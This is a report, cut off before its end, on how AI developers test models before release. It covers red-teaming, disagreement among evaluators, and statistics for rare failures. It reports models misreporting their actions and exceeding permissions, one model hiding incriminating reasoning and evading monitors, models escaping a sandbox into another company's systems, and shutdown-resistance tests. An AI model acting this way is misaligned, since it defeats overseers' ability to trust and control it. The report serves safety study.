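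GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, is the best-known model whose launch OpenAI has since stopped over its behavior. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking with the user.

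The model was better than its predecessor in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). The improvement and the failures may be connected, because a model that gives up less easily has more opportunities to overstep its instructions. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning toward later versions of GPT-6 (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

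The decision was easier than the one in April 2025 because this time OpenAI had tests for the behavior, and the results were bad. It does not show what the company would do if the scores were good but a few testers were uneasy, which is the situation its promise was meant to cover.

A bad result doesn't always stop a launch. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports as one of its main findings that Astra was less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes could. OpenAI still released Astra on September 3, with additional monitoring, because the model did better on most other safety tests.

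One of those tests followed a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which held the answers. Staff then built "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it worked on protections of this kind. Six days after the launch, it added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

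### Reviews before the public release

The Hugging Face incident also showed that a review before public release can come too late, because it involved models that the public had no access to. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Adler, by then a co-founder of a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, who compared the incident to an airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

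OpenAI has since divided its process into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test models in sandboxes, closed environments with no live internet access. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, and that the protections change as it advances. Early on, when the company knows least about a model's behavior, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the product. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before most employees could use it as a coding agent.

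The company wants to support these decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a system. It borrowed the practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the guidelines propose that several senior people review each case and that any one of them can veto the training run. They also propose that training pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time.

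A safety case puts the burden of proof on developers. The April 2025 update went ahead because nobody had strong enough evidence against it. If its developers had needed to argue that the new reward signal was safe, a reviewer could have asked how they knew it would not encourage flattery, and they would have had no test to cite. But the reviewer would still have had to think of that question. And the guidelines concern training runs for the most advanced models, so it is unclear whether a modest update to a chatbot's personality would need a safety case.

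OpenAI has some ways to find questions that its reviewers haven't thought of. Its *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that search for misconduct by varying a task and observing how a model responds. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a search exposes a gap in the fixed tests, staff write a new test to cover it. The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 cover misleading users about obstacles and exceeding permissions, which are similar to the faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

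Outsiders have begun to check parts of this process. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they will not have the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

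### Would another company's rules have caught it?

The nonprofit METR, another of the four assessors, compared AI companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The policies also commonly include conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests during training, before release and after it.

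METR singles out NVIDIA and Cohere for looking beyond catastrophic risks to the risks of particular uses. Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, is mainly about catastrophe, so an update that only made Claude more flattering would probably not have crossed any of its thresholds. Anthropic might still have caught it, since its researchers had been studying sycophancy since at least 2023. But OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, and their work was not part of the release process when the company shipped the GPT-4o update.

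Companies with similar policies can also make different decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on new models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were judging different models on different evidence, much of it private, so outsiders had little basis for saying whether either was too cautious or not cautious enough.

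## What does red-teaming find and miss?

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a system fail. It is one of the few steps in a release review that can find a type of harm nobody has written a test for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's tabletop war games, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy.

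### Who does the attacking

A company's own staff can start red-teaming while the model is still secret, and they know where earlier versions were weak. But they tend to come from similar backgrounds and to look for harms developers have already listed rather than harms users might name. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) cites these criticisms and argues for public red-teaming exercises.

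In the autumn of 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online red-teaming exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

Contests with prizes can be much larger. The security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest to test AI agents. Participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models fail and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. They were competing for $171,800 and could keep trying new approaches, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

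In automated red-teaming, one model writes attacks on another. In a common method, the target model answers the attacker's prompt, a third model scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to revise its prompt. Repeating this cycle can produce thousands of attacks with little human effort, but somebody still has to tell the attacker what kind of harm to aim for.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

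OpenAI has invited outside experts to attack its most advanced models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

OpenAI's staff first choose what to test, based on early results, past trouble with the company's content rules, and the uses they expect. For each area, they try to write down what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause it. They then recruit testers suited to those areas. They prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. Testers can add to the staff's initial list.

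Next, staff decide which version of the model the testers will see. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but some of its faults will disappear before release. A nearly finished version gives more relevant results, but it may lack the public product's monitoring and rule enforcement. Testers can examine the complete system only after release, when the public is using it too.

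The testers also get instructions and an interface. OpenAI often leaves the instructions open when it is looking for new risks, but when it is checking a known risk, it may specify the topic, the kind of attacker to imitate, and the format of the results. An interface like ChatGPT's encourages testers to explore freely, while one built for labeling data steers them toward set tasks. For each finding, testers usually record the prompt and answer, the category, how serious they think it is, and why.

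Finally, staff compare the findings with OpenAI's written policies. When a finding fits no policy, the company has to decide whether it needs a new one. While testing GPT-4o's speech, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects departures from the approved voice. Staff can run that test on later versions without recruiting testers.

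For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on its testers' prompts. Another program then checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each request. This turns a few discoveries into a repeatable test with a score, but the test covers only variations on what the testers thought of.

Red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, and the results describe one version of a system that will soon change. Ahmad and colleagues expect red-teaming to get harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

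### Microsoft's distinction between red-teaming and benchmarks

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work. One is to start from the harm a product could do where people will use it, then work back to possible attacks. Another is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Microsoft also built a free tool, PyRIT, that automates much of the attacking and scoring, but people still have to choose which risks to test and judge answers on specialized subjects such as medicine.

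Another lesson is that red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, like OpenAI's offline evaluations. Red-teaming takes far more human effort and its results are harder to compare, but it can reveal new kinds of harm and risks specific to one product.

In one operation, the team tested whether a leading model could run a telephone-style scam. They got the model to accept the aim, described some persuasion techniques to it, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A benchmark that grades written answers one at a time would probably have missed this danger, which came from combining the model with tools that anyone can get.

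This was a proof of concept, and it leaves open how many people would fall for the scam. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming usually has this weakness. Exercises end when harmful content appears, and their reports rarely compare the result with what a determined person could do using ordinary tools such as web search. They propose a simple ratio:

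uplift = performance with the AI system ÷ performance with ordinary tools

If a fraudster deceives 12 people in 1,000 with the model's help and 10 without it, the model's uplift is 1.2. If the numbers were 50 and 10, the uplift would be 5, and the company should be much more worried. Measuring uplift takes experiments with people, which can last months, and for the worst harms researchers would have to use harmless substitute tasks.

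At Microsoft, the red team's job is only to find risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. So a company can fail to act on a harm even after a very good red team has found it.

### Instructions shape what testers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the instructions given to people and programs in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions were a single sentence and others were over 500 words. Some did not define what would count as a harmful answer.

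The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta and three other organizations, and had a language model rewrite each one to target physical harm, psychological harm, or harm to people's autonomy. They also varied how precisely the instructions named the risk. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making a particular poison. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. One attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each set and used them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

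| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision of the risk | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, most specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or topics | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. On one well-defended model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and more precise versions only about 5%, apparently because naming a well-known danger triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%.

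Feffer and colleagues also found that a typical difference between target models changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical difference between areas of harm changed them by a factor of about 1.24. So the area of harm that organizers choose affects those odds nearly as much as the model they test. If an exercise finds few harms in some area, the model may be safe there, or the instructions may have been poor.

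The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on precision. The researchers did not vary these features separately from the rest of the five original texts, so the texts that included examples may have worked better for some other reason. In addition, all the attackers were programs, and human testers might respond differently to the same wording. The main patterns did hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger, proprietary model as attacker and then as target.

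### What counts as a successful attack?

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. A person or a program has to decide which answers count as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers for *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or let a program judge what was harmful.

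To see how much this matters, the researchers sent 520 harmful requests, using the same kind of attack, to each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They ran eight automated evaluators from the papers on the 1,040 answers, and one of the researchers labeled every answer by hand. On the same Llama 3 answers, the attack's success rate was 1.9% according to one evaluator and 7.7% according to another. The first evaluator made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, and the second made it look more dangerous. The human labels showed little difference, with 5.0% for Llama 3 and 4.2% for Llama 2.

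One evaluation method counts any answer as harmful unless it contains a stock phrase of refusal. When a model responded to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, the method counted the joke as a successful attack. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checked only the answers, flagged many refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. Some disagreements between evaluators came from different definitions of harm. An evaluator with no category for misinformation will tend to miss fake news, however convincing.

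All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and in nearly all of those the attack had clearly failed. But they split on 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher considered successful attacks. The human labels are one person's judgment, and the models were small and old, so the exact rates tell us little about current systems. A second, stronger attack scored far higher than the first with all eight evaluators, so large differences did not depend on which evaluator was used. A company should be much more careful when comparing two versions of a model that differ by a few points.

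### Languages, cultures and ages

Testers' backgrounds matter because more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asia-Pacific countries, test four models for cultural stereotypes. The organizers told them to write as ordinary users would. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that 1,335 of 2,209 submissions succeeded, 86.1% of them with a single prompt. Questions about flattering traits worked particularly well. For example, a model might name the South Korean province with the prettiest people, a stereotype that an evaluator looking for insults could easily miss.

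Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the successes and English prompts 30.6%. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but IMDA accepts that the testers' command of each language affected the result.

Other evidence on language is mixed. In one case from IMDA's second event, which tested whether applications would leak protected data, a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026)). *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measured how far AI agents would go in completing illegal tasks and found no consistent difference between languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% in English, 47.9% in Hindi and 44.5% in Telugu. Microsoft's team also found that the English-only safety training of its Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish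 and Dutch. The team warned that this might not hold for languages with less training data, and Khmer is probably one of them.

Automated evaluators have trouble with languages too. In a joint exercise by several governments, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and had both a language model and human experts judge the answers. The model's judgments differed substantially from the experts' in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

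Translation is also limited because the prompt keeps its original author's idea of what is harmful. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 red-teaming researchers for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. One pointed out that multilingual is not the same as multicultural, and none reported working with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

Inviting the people a harm affects helps with this, but the work can be hard on them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) asked 20 people who face stereotyping to get a language model to produce stereotypes. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, and another 14 were ambiguous. They found the task mentally demanding and emotionally taxing.

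Children are even harder to include. The NIST exercise was open to almost any US resident aged 18 or over. The age limit is understandable, since the event asked participants to seek out harmful answers, but it means an exercise like this can show only how adults imagine a thirteen-year-old would use the homework helper.

### Harm in friendly conversations

Red-teamers mostly imitate attackers, who need only one bad answer. This makes red-teaming good at finding misuse and broken safeguards, but much less suited to finding harm that builds up in ordinary use, where the user isn't trying to break anything and may enjoy every conversation.

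Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish users who try to get harmful content from users who come across it by accident. They think the second case is probably worse, even when the content is the same. Most research on AI safety still assumes an attacker. Microsoft's team has therefore also played distressed users, such as people grieving a loved one or talking about self-harm, and is working with experts in psychology and medicine on guidelines for judging the model's replies.

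This makes red-teaming broader, but the sessions are still short. In the study with targets of stereotyping, they lasted 45 minutes and the longest exchange had 26 turns. Emotional reliance on a chatbot may take months to develop, and each reply along the way can be kind and sensible. Someone who plays a lonely person for an afternoon will not start neglecting their friends. Sycophancy is easier to catch because it can show up in one answer, but in April 2025 a tester looking for forbidden content would have had little reason to report that ChatGPT was too enthusiastic about a business plan.

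Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reality Check* that developers combine red-teaming with field testing. Hundreds or thousands of people would use a system in a semi-controlled setting for several days or weeks while researchers record what they do with it and how their behavior changes. Red-teaming would find the failures, and field testing would show how common they are in regular use. Field testing would also come closer to measuring reliance than any role play, though a few weeks may be too short, and a company rushing to release its next model may not want to wait.

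Red-teamers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, as OpenAI did in its test of emotional reliance, so their results aren't meant to show how common a harm is. Repeating each prompt helps a little. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures, which gives some idea of how often that prompt produces a stereotype. As with the homework helper, the company would also need to know how often users send such prompts, and any forecast based on attacks needs further statistical assumptions.

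This defense is fair if companies use red-teaming to search for harms, but not if they present an exercise that found few problems as evidence that a product is safe. A few dozen invited experts may not have tried what a billion users will.

Majumdar and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that red-teaming began as a way to challenge a whole plan and AI companies have reduced it to finding flaws in a finished model. They want it to cover every stage of a system's life, from first idea to retirement. Before anyone builds a system, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might be worse off. Later it would examine the training data, the way people will interact with the product, and whether the company's monitoring would detect a slow change in behavior.

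The criticism doesn't fit all current practice. Microsoft's team tests whole products, and in one video application it found an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. But that is still a technical flaw, and Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to question the company's own decisions. Before there was a new version of GPT-4o to attack, such a team could have challenged the plan to train it on users' thumbs-up ratings.

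It is harder to see how a company would organize this. A red team that examines everything from a system's business case to its retirement begins to look like all of risk management, and it would need enough authority to tell senior colleagues that their idea is bad. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would require organizational changes and create significant coordination problems.

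## Can a small test reveal rare failures?

Unlike red-teaming, a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use can show how common a failure is. But ChatGPT's users send billions of messages each day, so a failure too rare to turn up in a test of even 100,000 prompts can still happen to thousands of people.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability p, and each test is independent of the others. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, so

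chance of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)^n

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would still pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. Any higher rate would make a clean result less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. When no test fails, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. If 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 4.4 billion daily messages got a bad answer, that would be about 13 million bad answers a day, and a clean result on 1,000 tests can't rule out failures on that scale.

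Now take a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | About 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A billion conversations would contain about 1,000 of these failures, yet a developer who ran 100,000 tests would most likely see none.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than seeing one failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly ten million tests. That many tests would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 varies by about 10 from chance alone.

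Kim and colleagues found a way to measure rare failures with far fewer tests. They gave three fairly small models school mathematics problems built from templates, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures clustered around certain values. In one template, 82% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. So the researchers had a program learn which versions caused trouble, tested those more often, and gave those failures less weight to compensate. If a value appears in 1% of all versions but half of the tested ones, each failure on it counts for one-fiftieth. This method, called importance sampling, cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. It also separated models that a benchmark would score as equal. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure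 rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

The weights are easy to calculate for a template because the researchers know every version and how common it is. Nobody has such a list for ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues also had to leave out some pairs of models and templates because failures were too rare to measure.

The simple formula also assumes that tests are independent, so it is less reliable when prompts are clustered. If 1,000 test prompts are rewordings of ten questions, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts would.

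### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models. When they took only the answer the model favored, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions. When they asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

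Finding rare failures by sampling a model directly takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues avoid most of this sampling by adjusting the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They sample from that version and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to write it. With 500 samples per question, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model can use it but outsiders can't.

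The estimates also changed sharply with the wording. The researchers had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about making people feel inferior, the riskiest rewrite raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A developer who tests one wording of a question therefore knows little about how the model will respond to other wordings.

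Safety training makes the remaining failures harder to find. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that undesirable outputs are often common in newly trained models, and that later training and guardrails make them improbable but do not eliminate them. A safer model therefore needs a larger test to reveal them.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Anthropic researchers and others have tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that any one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. This helps the developer even if every test answer was safe, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries is much more likely to cause trouble than one that fails once in a billion.

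The next step is to rank the prompts by elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few at the top, and a larger set of prompts tends to include one with a higher probability than any in a smaller set. Jones and colleagues define an extreme quantile, written here as P(n), as the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. A test with 1,000 prompts gives a rough idea of P(1,000). To estimate the risk from 100,000 prompts, the developer needs P(100,000), which the test is too small to measure.

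The researchers then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Probabilities of 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 become scores of about −2.63, −2.22 and 0.37. The conversion is useful because the highest scores tend to follow a straight line. If S is the share of prompts that score above some high value, then

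log S ≈ a × score + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores.

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which

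S = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(score − μ)/β)

and μ and β are constants. For high scores ε is tiny, so 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ −(score − μ)/β, which is a straight line with slope −1/β. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the regular way that language models improve with more training, then check it against data.

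To fit the line, they take only the ten highest scores in the test and estimate what share of prompts would reach each one. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the estimated share is about 1 in 1,001 for the highest score and 2 in 1,001 for the second highest. They then calculate a and b using ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to points.

Finally, they extend the line. Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S = 1/n at that point. Then

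log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

and P(n) = e^(−e^(−Q)) converts the score back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt on the line has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5, which gives the following forecast.

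| Rarity of the prompt | Chance that it produces the behavior | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Among 100,000 prompts, the developer should expect at least one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts, though the small test would probably not have produced any.

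### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues needed deployments small enough to measure, so they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 hazardous chemical and biological topics. They measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They then fitted the line to a small set of prompts and compared the forecast with the highest probability in a much larger set.

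For misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts of the worst prompt were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

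The direction of an error matters for safety as well as its size, because a company that underestimates a risk may release a model it should have held back. The line's estimate for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence, which is easy to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and a program checked the answers for a telltale keyword. The forecasts' average error was about 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

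The method can also be used when nobody is attacking the model. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

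The models are from 2024, and the largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 90,000 prompts to a day of ChatGPT use would require extrapolating by another factor of nearly 50,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales but could not check, because that would take millions or billions of queries.

### Later tests of the line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that each of eleven open models would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the real probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

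This is a harsh test because the forecasts came from only 44 prompts, so the "ten highest scores" were almost a quarter of the sample. The researchers also reported the size at which each model's results looked worst. But real users do some rare and peculiar things, so their prompts also differ from the ones that Jones and colleagues used, which were all generated by giving the same model the same kind of instruction.

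Schwarzer and Niekum use a game to demonstrate the problem. A model must keep a password secret, and most of the prompts are moderately clever attempts to extract it, but 0.32% are attacks that a program has optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will very probably contain at least one. When the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes the ordinary attempts quite well but does not predict the attack that succeeds.

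They also found that the method tends to overestimate when its assumptions hold. The highest scores in a test are, on average, rarer than the method estimates from their ranks, so the fitted line rises too fast. When the line is extended to 100 times the size of the test, it gives, on average, the worst case expected from about 4.6 times that many prompts. This may be why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. This tendency offers some protection against small errors, but none against a kind of prompt that the test never included.

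The researchers propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it until its highest scores fit the line, without letting it become riskier. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt broke the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered normally. The researchers acknowledge that training a model against a risk score can make the score less trustworthy, because the model may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

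*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The method finds, say, the tenth of the prompts that produce the longest answers, generates more prompts like them, finds the worst tenth of those, and so on. After three rounds, it has reached behavior with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. It needs only a few hundred queries and no access to the model's internals.

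However, a program generates the prompts by converting random numbers into words, which is not how people write. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. So a company can now measure very rare behavior on an artificial distribution of prompts, but it cannot tell from this measurement how many users the behavior will affect.

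### Failures nobody has seen yet

All these methods start from a behavior that somebody has chosen to measure. A developer would also like to know how likely the next failure is to be of a type it has never seen. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking center, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025):

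estimated missing mass = types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a company sorts 10,000 failure reports by type. Some types appear hundreds of times, and 40 appear exactly once. Dividing 40 by 10,000 gives an estimate that 0.4% of new reports, or about 1 in 250, will describe a type of failure the company has not seen.

The company can learn something about the failures it hasn't seen from those it has. A report's type would be new to someone who had read all the other reports only if that type appeared once. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 reports, or 0.4%.

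The algebra leads to the same place. A type with probability p stays unseen in n observations with probability (1 − p)^n, just as in the clean test. Adding up over all types:

average missing mass = sum of p(1 − p)^n

average estimate = sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1)

The two differ by at most 1/n, and the estimate is the slightly larger one.

In a single sample, the error can be much bigger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that the estimate is within

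1/n + 2.42 × √(log(4/γ)/n)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 reports and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows a missing mass of anywhere from zero to about 5.5%, when the estimate is 0.4%. It covers the worst possible case and the real error will usually be smaller, but shrinking the guaranteed margin to 0.4 points would take about 1.6 million reports.

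The 0.4% is a share of failure reports. If the 10,000 reports came from two million conversations that staff had checked, the chance that the next conversation contains a new type of failure is 40 in two million, or 1 in 50,000. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides failures into types. With a few broad types such as "bad advice", none will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. If every failure counts as its own type, the estimate will be 100%.

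*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from types that a developer has never seen to those it has seen too few times to be confident about. This is probably closer to what a developer needs when deciding whether to release, because a developer that has seen a type twice knows it exists but hardly has enough cases to test a fix.

### Does the estimate protect users?

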